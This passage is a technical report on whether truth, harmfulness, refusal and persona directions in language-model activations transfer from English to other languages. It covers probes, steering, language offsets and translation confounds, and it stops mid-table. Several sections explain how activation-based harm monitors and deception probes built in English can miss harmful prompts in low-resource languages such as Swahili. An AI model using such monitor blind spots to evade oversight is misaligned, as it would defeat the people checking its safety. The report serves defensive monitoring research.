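# Language-general and language-specific parts of concept directions in multilingual models

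## Background: activations, concept directions and multilingual models

As a large language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers have found directions in the space of these numbers that track concepts. For example, the activations for texts that state something true, or ask for something harmful, lie further along a particular direction than those for texts that do not. Engineers can monitor a model by measuring how far its activations lie along a concept direction, and can change its behavior by pushing the activations along it. Most of these directions come from English text, but the models answer in dozens of languages. Experiments are needed to determine how much of a direction found in English represents the concept and how much is specific to English.

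### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model receives text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of 100,000 to 260,000 entries in current models. A separate program, the tokeniser, splits the text into tokens before the model runs. Developers build the vocabulary from a sample of text by merging character sequences that occur often into single tokens. Rare sequences stay split into smaller pieces, sometimes single bytes. English dominates the sample, so English text needs relatively few tokens. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, ran 11 tokenisers over parallel texts (texts with the same meaning in several languages, usually made by translation) and found that every African language in the set needed more tokens per word than English. With the tokeniser of GPT-5, the median was 1.88 times as many, and Amharic, which has its own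 script, needed 7.4 times as many. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that small languages in Latin script need relatively few extra tokens, while small languages in other scripts need many more, up to 19 times the English count for Shan, a language of Myanmar, with the tokeniser of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

A language model turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. Part of the update comes from attention, which carries over information from earlier tokens, and part from a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. The running sum is called the residual stream, and from here on "activation" means its value for one token at one layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next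 token. *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used fairly small models. Qwen-0.5B has 24 layers and activations of 1,024 numbers, and Qwen-7B has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers.

A model produces many activations for one text, so an experimenter has to choose which to use. Li and colleagues used the activation at the last token because it can draw on all the text before it. Others average the activations over all the tokens in the model's response. The experimenter also has to choose a layer, and a concept that is easy to read from the middle layers can be harder to read from layers near the end.

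Developers train a multilingual model to predict the next token in text from many languages, some of which are much more common in the training data than others. The model uses one set of weights for all of them, so it processes Swahili and English with the same layers and the same few thousand activation dimensions per token.

### Concepts as directions

An activation of two numbers can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper. An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, where lengths and angles work the same way. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares features to sliders, because a model processing an input moves its state by different amounts along thousands of directions at once. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent meaningful properties as directions.

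The linear representation hypothesis has a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, and a weak version, in which some are. The strong version looks false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) lists counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. Lee and colleagues doubt that the weak version should be called a hypothesis, because it is so hard to refute. They argue that a claim of linearity is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the definition of the feature and the dataset. The definition can make a large difference. In a small model trained on moves of the board game Othello, linear classifiers that looked for black and white pieces in the activations were right 62 to 75% of the time, while classifiers that looked for "my" pieces and "your" pieces reached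 99%. By the same reasoning, a claim of linearity should also specify the language of the dataset.

The simplest way to find a concept's direction is the difference in means, which is the average activation of texts with the concept minus the average activation of texts without it. For example, suppose that activations had only two numbers, and that three true statements gave (4, 6), (5, 7) and (6, 5) while three false ones gave (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2). Their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by the length gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A statement's score is found by multiplying each number in its activation by the matching number in the direction and adding the results. The true statement at (4, 6) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.2, and the other two score 8.6 and 7.6. The false ones score 2.2, 3.6 and 2.6. A threshold of 5.3, halfway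 between the two groups' average scores, sorts all six correctly. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) computes a harmfulness score for prompts in the same way, using thousands of dimensions and hundreds of prompts.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from activations, so the score with its threshold is a probe. The common alternative is the logistic probe, which has one weight for each number in the activation. Training adjusts the weights until the weighted sum, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, predicts the labels as well as possible. The weights then serve as the direction, which need not match the difference in means. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes a case in which truth lies along one direction and an unrelated property lies along another that is not perpendicular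 to it. Training tilts the logistic probe's direction away from the truth direction, because this cancels the interference from the unrelated property and separates the training examples better. The difference in means still points along the truth direction, as long as the unrelated property is equally common among true and false statements. In the paper's experiments on LLaMA-2 models, the two kinds of probe classified statements about equally well, but intervening along the difference in means had more influence on the model's answers.

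Such an intervention is called steering, and it usually means adding a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model runs. In the example, adding the full difference (3, 4) to the false statement at (2, 3) gives (5, 7), the position of one of the true statements. One can also remove a direction by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it, which makes the score zero and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

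The direction that best detects a concept may not be the best one for steering it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a family of directions ranging from a covariance-adjusted probe to the plain difference in means. For both truthfulness and sentiment, in every model, the best steering direction was closer to the difference in means than the best detector was. This gap appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. So even if an English probe works in Swahili, English steering may not.

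With all these methods, a direction extracted from a limited set of texts can pick up differences between the two groups other than the intended concept. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) connects this risk with superposition, the tendency of models to store many features in overlapping parts of the space. In the city statements that Marks and Tegmark used, such as "The city of Lyon is in France", truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the wording, so a direction extracted from those statements alone might track either. Inserting "not" changed the correlation to −0.63.

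A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that finds directions without labels, by learning to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is called a feature, and researchers work out afterwards what it tracks by looking at the texts on which it is active. A well-known example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Lee and colleagues recount that turning this feature up pushed the model's output towards the bridge.

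### Measures of similarity and separation

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. If Swahili versions of the six statements gave a difference of (4, 3), its cosine similarity with the English (3, 4) would be (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. In 4,096 dimensions, almost any two directions picked at random are close to perpendicular, with a cosine rarely more than 0.05 from zero, so 0.4 is far above what random directions would give. Real activations do not spread evenly through the space, however, so the true chance level can be higher. Sampling noise also keeps two extractions of the same direction from agreeing perfectly. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) extracted one English direction twice and found a cosine similarity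 of 0.969 between the two results, which is a fairer ceiling for its comparisons than 1.

Cosine similarity compares directions, whereas AUROC measures how well the scores along one direction separate two groups of texts. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, and random guessing gives 0.5. In the example, the true statement scores higher than the false one in all nine pairs, so the AUROC is 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require a threshold.

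The silhouette score measures how well two groups separate in the whole space, rather than along any one direction. For each point, *a* is the average distance to the other members of its own group, and *b* is the average distance to the members of the other group. The point's value is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two, and the score is the average over all points. The true statement at (5, 7) has *a* ≈ 1.8 and *b* ≈ 5.9, which gives about 0.69. A score near 1 means the groups are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

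### High-, medium- and low-resource languages

Developers rarely publish how much text of each language went into a model, so researchers instead use the language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. A language counts as high-resource if its share is above 1%, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. Lai, Ngo and colleagues (2023) used these cut-offs early on in *ChatGPT Beyond English* and added an "extremely low" tier below 0.01%, which included Swahili. Later work mostly counts the languages in that tier as low-resource. The figures here come from Lai, Ngo and colleagues and count first- and second-language speakers together.

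| Language | Share of Common Crawl (%) | Speakers (millions) | Resource level |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.88 | 1,452 | high |
| German | 5.88 | 134 | high |
| Indonesian | 0.80 | 199 | medium |
| Hindi | 0.16 | 602 | medium |
| Bengali | 0.093 | 272 | low |
| Telugu | 0.018 | 95 | low |
| Swahili | 0.0077 | 71 | low |

English has about 20 times as many speakers as Swahili but about 6,000 times its share of the archive. The low tier also includes official EU languages. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024) lists Latvian at 0.088%, and Irish and Maltese each below 0.01%.

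The measure is rough. Common Crawl (2024), the organisation behind the archive, counts HTML pages, not words or tokens, by the main language that an automatic detector assigns to them. The counts also don't include information about what a developer kept after filtering or added from elsewhere. Yoo and colleagues suspect, for instance, that the Qwen models, which come from a Chinese developer, saw more Chinese than the archive's share would suggest. Languages can also change tier, and Indonesian and Bengali are each one tier higher in the list that Yoo and colleagues made from the November 2024 statistics. Li and colleagues don't use these cut-offs. They classify languages by the general volume of digital content and linguistic resources, and count Hindi as low-resource. Comparing "low-resource" results between papers therefore requires some care.

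### A monitor built in English

Li and colleagues observed in 2024 that probing research had concentrated on English, one of roughly 7,000 spoken languages. In 2026, Yoo and colleagues wrote that directions were still almost always extracted from English and assumed to generalise. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that in practice directions can drift across languages as well as across layers, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

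An operator might use English prompts to build a monitor for harmful requests, with one direction and one threshold, and a user might then write in Swahili. The direction may separate harmful from harmless requests less well in Swahili than in English, which would lower the AUROC. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained a logistic probe on English alone. Its AUROC in Swahili was 0.991 when the harmless prompts were plainly harmless, but 0.786 when their wording resembled that of harmful ones.

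Scores can also shift without losing their separation. If all six scores in the worked example dropped by 4, the AUROC would still be 1, but a monitor with its threshold fixed at 5.3 would miss every true statement. Aziz and colleagues found a downward shift of this kind for harmful prompts in low-resource languages. In practice, we therefore need to know whether a monitor built in English measures the same thing, on the same scale, in Swahili.

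## What it means for a concept direction to be shared across languages

Researchers who call a concept direction "shared" may mean that the English and Swahili directions point the same way. They may also mean that a threshold set on English texts works on Swahili texts, or that steering with the English direction changes the model's Swahili answers. Any of these can be true while another is false. Splitting a language's average activation into parts helps explain why.

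### Splitting the average activation into parts

Take a concept such as truth, and label each text *y* = 1 if it has the concept and *y* = 0 if it does not. At one layer of one model, let a(*L*, *y*) be the average activation of the texts in language *L* with label *y*. We can write it as

a(*L*, *y*) = m + o(*L*) + *y* [g + s(*L*)]

Here m is a baseline common to all the languages, and o(*L*) is the language offset, the shift that language *L* adds regardless of the text's content. The concept contributes g, the language-general part, and s(*L*), the language-dependent part. To give the parts definite values, we require o(*L*) and s(*L*) each to average zero over the languages. The formula then fits any set of averages exactly, so evidence for a shared direction has to come from how large s(*L*) is compared with g, not from a good fit.

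Texts without the concept average m + o(*L*), and texts with it average m + o(*L*) + g + s(*L*). Subtracting gives the difference in means for language *L*:

a(*L*, 1) − a(*L*, 0) = g + s(*L*)

The offset cancels, however large it is, because both groups of texts are in the same language. If the true statements were in English and the false ones in Swahili, the difference would also contain o(English) − o(Swahili), and the resulting direction would partly detect English.

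Since s(*L*) averages zero, g is the average of the languages' differences in means, so it depends on which languages the experimenter includes. For example, Aziz and colleagues pooled ten high-resource languages to get a harmfulness direction. That direction is general across those ten, but whether it extends to Amharic would have to be tested separately.

### A worked example

Suppose that activations had only three numbers and that all texts of one kind in one language had the same activation. English texts without the concept sit at (0, 0, 0) and English texts with it at (4, 0, 0). The English direction is then the first coordinate, and the halfway threshold is 2. Swahili texts sit elsewhere:

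| Texts | Activation | Score on the English direction | Verdict at threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, without the concept | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | absent |
| English, with the concept | (4, 0, 0) | 4 | present |
| Swahili, without the concept | (−3, 5, 0) | −3 | absent |
| Swahili, with the concept | (−1, 5, 2) | −1 | absent |

The difference in means is (4, 0, 0) for English and (2, 0, 2) for Swahili, and their cosine similarity is 8 / (4 × 2.83) = 0.71. The English direction ranks the Swahili texts perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, because texts with the concept score −1 and texts without it score −3. Yet the English monitor would miss every Swahili text that has the concept.

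This happens for two reasons. First, Swahili texts without the concept score 3 lower than English texts without it, because part of the offset lies along the English direction. The 5 in the second coordinate doesn't affect the score, since it is perpendicular to that direction. Second, the concept raises the score by only 2 in Swahili, compared with 4 in English. Adding 3 to every Swahili score would correct for the offset, but Swahili texts with the concept would then score exactly 2, which is the threshold.

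Averaging the two differences gives g = (3, 0, 1), which leaves s(English) = (1, 0, −1) and s(Swahili) = (−1, 0, 1). If we add Spanish, and its difference is the same as the English one, the language-general part becomes (3.33, 0, 0.67). s(Swahili) then becomes (−1.33, 0, 1.33), which is a third larger even though the Swahili difference hasn't changed.

### Five senses of "shared"

Languages can share a concept's direction, its strength, its threshold, the layer at which it appears, or its effect on behaviour.

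Cosine similarity measures how closely two languages' directions for a concept align. A probe can transfer even when the cosine is well below 1. If the cosine is positive, texts with the concept score higher on average along the other language's direction than texts without it, and how well the two groups separate then depends on how much scores vary within each group. Cosine similarity also depends on how strong the concept is. If the language-specific part s(*L*) is perpendicular to the shared part g, the cosine between g and g + s(*L*) is |g| / √(|g|² + |s(*L*)|²). This is 0.71 when the two parts are equally long and 0.95 when g is three times as long. The same amount of language dependence therefore lowers the cosine more for a weak concept than for a strong one. Sampling noise lowers the cosine further.

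The strength of a concept is the length of its difference in means, which measures how far the concept moves the activation. Researchers often rescale directions to length 1, which discards this information. A concept can be strong in a language even when its direction there differs from the English one. Yoo and colleagues found this in Qwen3-32B for the assistant persona direction, which separates the model's ordinary assistant behaviour from role-play. The Chinese direction had a cosine of only 0.62 with the English one, lower than for any other high-resource language, but it was the longest of all 31, at 28.25 against 23.17 for English.

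A threshold carries over from one language to another only if the scores fall in the same range in both. This depends on the strength and on how much of the offset lies along the direction, neither of which can be determined from the cosine. When a threshold doesn't carry over, a few labelled examples can help. For harmfulness, Aziz and colleagues often improved an English-style threshold with one or two examples of each kind in the target language.

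The formula describes a single layer, but a concept may be easiest to find at different layers in different languages. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, extracted refusal directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts. At layer 30, the layer she used for English, the Bashkir direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the English one, with a cosine of about −0.01. The two aligned best around layers 35 to 40, while Tajik aligned best with English around layers 20 to 25. A comparison at layer 30 alone would have made the Bashkir and English directions look unrelated. These results come from one model, and directions that align at some layer may not have the same effect there.

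The formula also doesn't cover the effect on behaviour, because the model's later layers have to turn the activation into an answer. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for idiom, metaphor, irony and sarcasm in up to six languages. They asked models to continue plain image captions and counted how often the continuation contained the intended figure of speech. In Qwen3-8B, Bengali directions raised that rate by an average of 18.9 percentage points in other languages, but directions from other languages lowered it by an average of 0.6 points in Bengali. German showed the reverse pattern, as its directions raised the rate by 6.7 points in other languages, while directions from other languages raised it by 19.4 points in German.

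The Bengali texts yielded a usable direction, but Qwen3-8B barely responded to steering when it wrote in Bengali. This may be partly because the model is generally poor at figurative Bengali. When Liu and colleagues explicitly asked for a figure of speech in Bengali, it produced the intended one only 20.8% of the time, compared with 61.1% for Ministral-3-8B, which also responded better to steering in Bengali. A failed steering experiment in one language therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the direction in that language.

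### Removing the language offset

If the offset makes a threshold unreliable, an obvious remedy is per-language centring, which estimates the offset as the average activation of a language's texts and subtracts it from each activation in that language. *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (2020) is an early description of the method. The reasoning is that the average mostly reflects features common to most sentences of a language, such as its function words, because the meanings of individual sentences largely cancel out. The method remains in use, for example as a baseline for multilingual search in *SHIFT* (2026).

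The standard evidence for language-specific mean shifts comes from *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2022). The paper studied XLM-R, a model trained to fill in hidden words in 100 languages. For each of 88 languages, the researchers computed the average activation and the directions in which activations varied most around it. The averages differed, but the variation around them was similar. In layers 6 to 11, the variation in two languages typically differed by less than a five-degree rotation would cause.

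When Chang and colleagues moved XLM-R's activations from one language's average to another's, the model predicted more words in the second language. When they also removed variation along directions that the second language doesn't use, the share of predicted tokens in that language rose from 10% to 47%, and the share in the original language fell from 75% to 21%. The offset therefore helps determine which language the model writes. A monitor can safely subtract it from a copy of the activation, but subtracting it inside a running model may change the language of the answer.

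Centring works only as well as the estimate of the offset. If the Swahili sample is about farming and the English one about software, their averages will differ by topic as well as by language. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) addresses this with parallel texts. It averages the activations over all tokens in each language, then subtracts an average representing the languages' shared content. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares this stable offset with an estimate that subtracts the average over each problem's translations, then looks for shifts that recur across problems. Translation still changes the wording and the tokens, so the paper refers to "language-associated variation, not pure language".

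Centring also depends on the mix of positive and negative texts in each language's sample. In the worked example, balanced samples have averages of (2, 0, 0) in English and (−2, 5, 1) in Swahili. After centring, the English texts score 2 and −2 and the Swahili texts score 1 and −1, so a single threshold of 0 sorts them all. If the Swahili sample instead came from ordinary traffic and contained no texts with the concept, its average would be (−3, 5, 0). Swahili texts without the concept would then score 0 after centring, which is exactly the threshold. For a rare concept such as harmfulness, an operator should therefore use a similar mix in each language.

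Centring also leaves s(*L*) unchanged, because it adds the same amount to every score in a language and so cannot change their order. Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Fair Fact-Checking* about a model whose answer is a linear function of the activation, so they combine the shift with a rotation.

In principle, a model might not need such a correction. *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (Bafna, Verma and colleagues, 2026) constructs a space in which each point consists of a concept vector, which is the same in every language, and a language offset in separate dimensions. In this report's notation, s(*L*) is zero and every offset is perpendicular to every concept vector, so direction, strength and threshold would all carry over from English.

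Bafna and colleagues proved that the number of extra dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages, and that about 30 are enough for 7,000 languages. They also required each word to lie closer to its translations than to any other word, and their construction does this by keeping the offsets close together. A shortage of dimensions therefore can't explain why languages differ in real models. However, the theorem shows only that a suitable arrangement of points exists, and training may not produce it. In small models they trained, the structure got worse as they added languages, by an amount that depended on the computing budget and how they sampled the languages.

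### How large the parts are in a translation model

*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (Mathewson, 2026) measured the language-general and language-specific parts in NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages. Mathewson used a small version with 600 million parameters and took activations for 101 basic concepts, such as "water" and "night", in 135 languages from its encoder, the half of the model that reads the source text. He split each word's activation into four parts rather than comparing texts with and without one concept. The four parts are an overall average, a part for the concept, a part for the language, and an interaction, which is whatever is particular to that concept in that language. The concept part corresponds to g and the interaction to s(*L*).

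| Input | Concept | Language | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words on their own | 44.7% | 25.7% | 29.6% |
| Words inside an English sentence | 64.4% | 3.8% | 31.8% |

The percentages are shares of the total variance. The language part cancels in a concept direction, so the important comparison is between the concept and interaction parts. For words on their own, the interaction was about two-thirds as large as the concept part, so NLLB-200 is well short of the ideal case. When Mathewson placed each word in the English sentence "I saw a … near the river", the language part almost vanished, but the interaction hardly changed. The size of the language offset evidently depends heavily on the surrounding text.

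Some of the interaction comes from flaws in the word list. Words such as "bark" and "lie" have two meanings in English, and translating them means picking one. But the interaction also has structure. When "man" was displaced from its usual position in a language, "woman" tended to be displaced in a similar direction. For words on their own, the average cosine between such displacements was 0.23 across 15 related pairs and about zero across seven unrelated ones. Subtracting "man" from "woman" within a language would therefore cancel some of the interaction as well as the offset.

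To measure the effect of centring, Mathewson divided the average distance between different concepts by the average distance between translations of the same concept. For words on their own, this ratio was 1.15, barely above the 1.01 he got by shuffling the concept labels. Centring each language raised it to 2.46. Subtracting one overall average from every language raised it only to 1.76, so most of the gain came from treating the languages separately. Shared spelling can't explain the result, because the ratio reached 2.60 when he compared only languages with different scripts. Inside the English sentence, where there was little offset to remove, the ratio rose from 2.25 to 2.69.

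The same data show why a high cosine needs a baseline. Mathewson computed the difference between two concepts in each language and compared it with the average difference over all languages. The average cosine was 0.82 for related pairs, such as "fire" and "water", and 0.86 for unrelated pairs, such as "stone" and "sleep". Unrelated concepts lie further apart, so the language-dependent part changes the direction of their difference less. After he adjusted for distance, the related pairs were more consistent than the unrelated ones.

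These percentages may not hold for a chat model. NLLB-200 learned only from translated texts. This training favors similar activations for equivalent sentences, which probably enlarges the concept part. The encoder also receives a tag naming the source language, which could itself produce some of the offset. A chat model gets no such tag and must usually reply in the language of the prompt, so the same activations have to carry both the language and the meaning. "Water" is also a single word with a dictionary translation, whereas harmfulness and truth are properties of whole texts, and developers train chat models to respond to harmfulness in particular ways. Finally, Mathewson tested only one version of NLLB-200.

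### Which part does the steering

Liu and colleagues carried out a related test on four chat models, with steering as the measure. For each target language, they averaged the directions for the same figure of speech from the other languages, which is an estimate of g that leaves the target language out. They then removed from the target language's own direction everything that lay along this average, and called the rest the residual. The residual differs slightly from s(*L*), because it is perpendicular to the average. In the worked example, it would be (0, 0, 2) for Swahili. The results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over the available figures of speech, give the percentage of continuations that contained the intended one:

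| Target language | No steering | Own direction | Average of the others | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.2 | 21.9 | 29.8 | 8.6 |
| German | 7.8 | 20.2 | 27.7 | 11.4 |
| Spanish | 5.4 | 12.9 | 23.7 | 3.5 |
| Chinese | 14.7 | 28.0 | 28.7 | 24.2 |
| Italian | 7.6 | 23.2 | 16.7 | 19.5 |
| Bengali | 1.1 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

In English, German and Spanish, the average of the other languages' directions steered better than the language's own direction, and the residual did little or nothing. Averaging may help by removing noise and quirks of the individual datasets. Across all four models, the average steered at least as well as the language's own direction in 15 of 24 combinations of model and language, and the residual steered worse than the language's own direction in all 24.

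In Chinese and Italian, however, the residual was still effective, and in Italian it beat the average. Liu and colleagues rescaled all the directions to the same length, so this result shows the residual's effect at full strength but not how much it contributes to the original direction. The residual may also reflect differences in genre and register as well as language, because the figurative examples came from a different source in each language and the literal ones were image captions.

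## Surface differences that can imitate or hide a shared direction

A probe trained on English may work in Swahili because the two languages share a concept direction. It may also work because some other feature of the text, such as an English instruction or greater length, correlates with the label in both languages. The probe can also fail even though the languages share the direction, for instance because the translation is wrong or the experimenter read the wrong layer.

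### Unbalanced labels

Pooling several languages into one dataset is risky when the label goes with the language. Suppose that a dataset mixes English and Swahili, and that English makes up 80% of the texts with the concept but only 20% of the texts without it. In the notation of the previous section, the average of the positive texts then contains 0.8 o(English) + 0.2 o(Swahili), and the average of the negative texts contains 0.2 o(English) + 0.8 o(Swahili). The difference in means is

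g + 0.8 s(English) + 0.2 s(Swahili) + 0.6 [o(English) − o(Swahili)]

The offsets cancel when all the texts are in one language, but here 0.6 times the gap between them remains. In the earlier worked example, the gap is (3, −5, 0), so the unwanted term is (1.8, −3, 0), which is almost as long as the sum of the concept terms, (3.6, 0, 0.4). Along the resulting direction, (5.4, −3, 0.4), English texts *without* the concept score 0 and Swahili texts *with* it score −19.6.

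A test set with the same imbalance would hardly reveal the problem, because the AUROC on it would be 0.96. Even a direction that detected only English would reach 0.80. Scoring each language separately would expose that direction, because its AUROC would be 0.5 in both languages. The imbalance can also make unrelated concepts look similar, because any two directions from datasets with this mix contain the same unwanted term. Computing the difference in means within each language and then averaging the results fixes this.

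### What translations have in common

Multilingual experiments often keep the instructions in English and translate only the content. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026), for example, reports that English instructions were sufficient, and often better, for models that grade answers in other languages, and uses them as its standard setup. How this affects a concept direction depends on whether the instruction varies with the label.

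An instruction that is the same in every prompt cancels out of the difference in means, but it also brings the languages' activations closer together, as the English sentence did in Mathewson's translation model. A threshold set on English might therefore work on Swahili in the experiment but fail for a user who writes only in Swahili.

An instruction that varies with the label can imitate a shared direction. Many deception datasets tell the model to be honest in half the prompts and to lie in the other half. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that the labels in these datasets record whether the model was told to lie, which matches whether it lied only to the extent that the model obeys. If the instructions are always in English, a probe can get the label from the English text and succeed in every language. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 deception probes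 trained with different instructions, datasets, token choices and layers. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the layer only 2.7%.

English answer words can also imitate a shared direction. If every prompt ends in "True" or "False", the last activation reflects the same English word in all the languages, and a probe may detect the word rather than the model's judgement. Asking "Is this false?" in half the prompts separates the word from the judgement. Varying the language of each part of the prompt measures the influence of English more generally. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026) records the languages of the instruction, the content and the response separately, and *LinguaMap* (2026) compares mixed prompts with prompts entirely in the target language.

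Names, digits, loanwords and punctuation often stay the same in translation, so they become the same tokens in both languages and the model starts from the same vectors. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) tested the effect by training small bilingual models on English and one of six other languages, while controlling which tokens the two languages shared. In one condition, the languages shared only tokens that had different meanings in each. For Turkish, Chinese, Arabic and Swahili, the activations of these tokens were more alike across languages than those of unshared tokens with similar meanings. Words with the same spelling also complicate patching tests, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another.

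Shared tokens also seem to help a model build representations that really are shared between languages. When Kallini and colleagues fine-tuned models on an English task and tested them in the other language, the models with no shared tokens performed much worse. An experimenter still needs to know whether the finished direction works on texts that have no tokens in common.

Translation also preserves cues that don't depend on particular tokens. If texts with the concept are longer in English, they will usually be longer in Swahili too. An English template translated into 30 languages gives 30 datasets with the same flaws, so agreement between them is not 30 independent pieces of evidence. For example, translations of Marks and Tegmark's city statements could easily keep the correlation between truth and probable wording.

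### What can hide a shared direction

**Translation errors.** Some translations change the meaning of a text so that its original label no longer fits. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, studied machine translations of English tests into other European languages. Translation errors were associated with a drop in accuracy of about 6 to 8 percentage points, even after the researchers adjusted for whether the model could solve the English original. In one French item, "Wrong" was translated as "Faux", which turned a moral judgement into a factual one.

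If a fraction *e* of the labels in each group are reversed at random, the difference in means shrinks to (1 − 2*e*) times its true length but keeps its direction on average. A probe that otherwise separated the groups perfectly would have an AUROC of about 1 − *e*. For *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), two bilingual annotators checked 50 translations each in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali and found that the original label was no longer valid in 2 to 4% of them. Random errors at that rate would lower a perfect AUROC only to about 0.96 to 0.98, so they can't explain a large failure. A repeated error such as "Faux" is more serious because it can change the direction.

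*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) describes an easy check for translation errors: comparing the numbers in nine translations of each item. This exposed missing and duplicated quantities, but it missed two Thai items that had lost the clause "than the other N combined". The researchers found those only by reading them.

**Token counts differ between languages.** With the single tokeniser in *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training* (2026), test sentences averaged 19.8 tokens in English, 59.5 in German and 57.5 in Finnish. Suppose only one token in a sentence carries the concept. Averaging over all tokens divides its contribution by about 20 in English and 60 in German, so the German difference in means is about a third as long. The direction is the same, but a threshold set on English would be too high for German.

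The tokeniser also affects the layer at which languages align. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained bilingual models with 16 layers and a fixed vocabulary size, and varied only the number of languages the tokeniser had to cover. They found the first layer at which at least 90% of English and German sentences had their own translation as the closest match in both directions. This was layer 13 with a tokeniser for 419 languages, layer 12 with one for 20, layer 11 with one for five, and layer 10 with one for two. A researcher who compared languages at layer 10 could therefore mistake the effect of a poor tokeniser for a lack of shared meaning.

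The last token of a statement can have a different role in different languages. The English statement "The city of Lyon is in France" ends with the name of the country. The Turkish version, "Lyon şehri Fransa'dadır", ends with a suffix that means "is in". In other texts the last token is a full stop or a fragment of a word. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that averaging over tokens gave better language directions than using the last token, and attributes this partly to punctuation at the ends of texts. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), results from the last token were sometimes unstable and varied between models.

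A direction extracted at the last token won't necessarily work at other tokens. When Sadeghi and Becker applied one at every token and kept each text's highest score, detection got worse. A better choice is a position with the same role in every language, such as the marker that ends the model's turn in a chat.

Comparing languages at one fixed layer can hide a shared direction. Ivanova's refusal directions aligned best with the English one at different layers in different languages. The best layer also varies for simpler properties. In *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations*, Kokot and Poelman (2025) trained probes on Glot500-m, a 12-layer model, to distinguish yes/no questions from questions with words such as "who" or "when". The best layer was 2 for Arabic, 5 for English and 11 for Russian.

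*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) concludes that both the layer and the multiplier, which sets the steering strength, need to be chosen for each language. The best layers do not always differ much, though. In *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026), they varied across languages and tasks, but in Llama-3.1-8B they clustered around layers 3 and 4.

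Comparing models at one fixed layer and steering strength can be misleading, and the same reasoning applies to languages. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) compared five sizes of Qwen3 in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* With a layer and strength picked by hand, the share of concepts they could steer varied from 25% to 88% across sizes. When they chose the layer and strength on some concepts and tested on others, the share was 71% to 100%, and the size of the effect showed no significant trend across model sizes. Separate test data are essential because trying 30 layers and reporting the highest cosine gives even two unrelated directions 30 chances to look alike.

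### Wording-only floors

A simple way to find out whether a probe is reading surface cues is to train a classifier that sees only the text. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the accuracy of such a classifier the floor. For truth probes, the classifier uses counts of short sequences of words and characters, without any language model. The share of the possible improvement that a probe achieves is

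(probe accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

On most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, the floor was close to chance (0.5). It was 0.65 for statements about Spanish–English translations, 0.97 for statements that one number is smaller than another, and 0.99 for statements that one number is larger. A probe trained and tested on either number dataset therefore provides little evidence about truth.

Transfer between datasets is a harder test. The table lists Garg's floors next to the accuracies Marks and Tegmark had published for difference-in-means probes on LLaMA-2 13B and 70B.

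| Trained on | Tested on | Floor | 13B probe | 70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than, smaller than | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, negated cities | Negated Spanish–English translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
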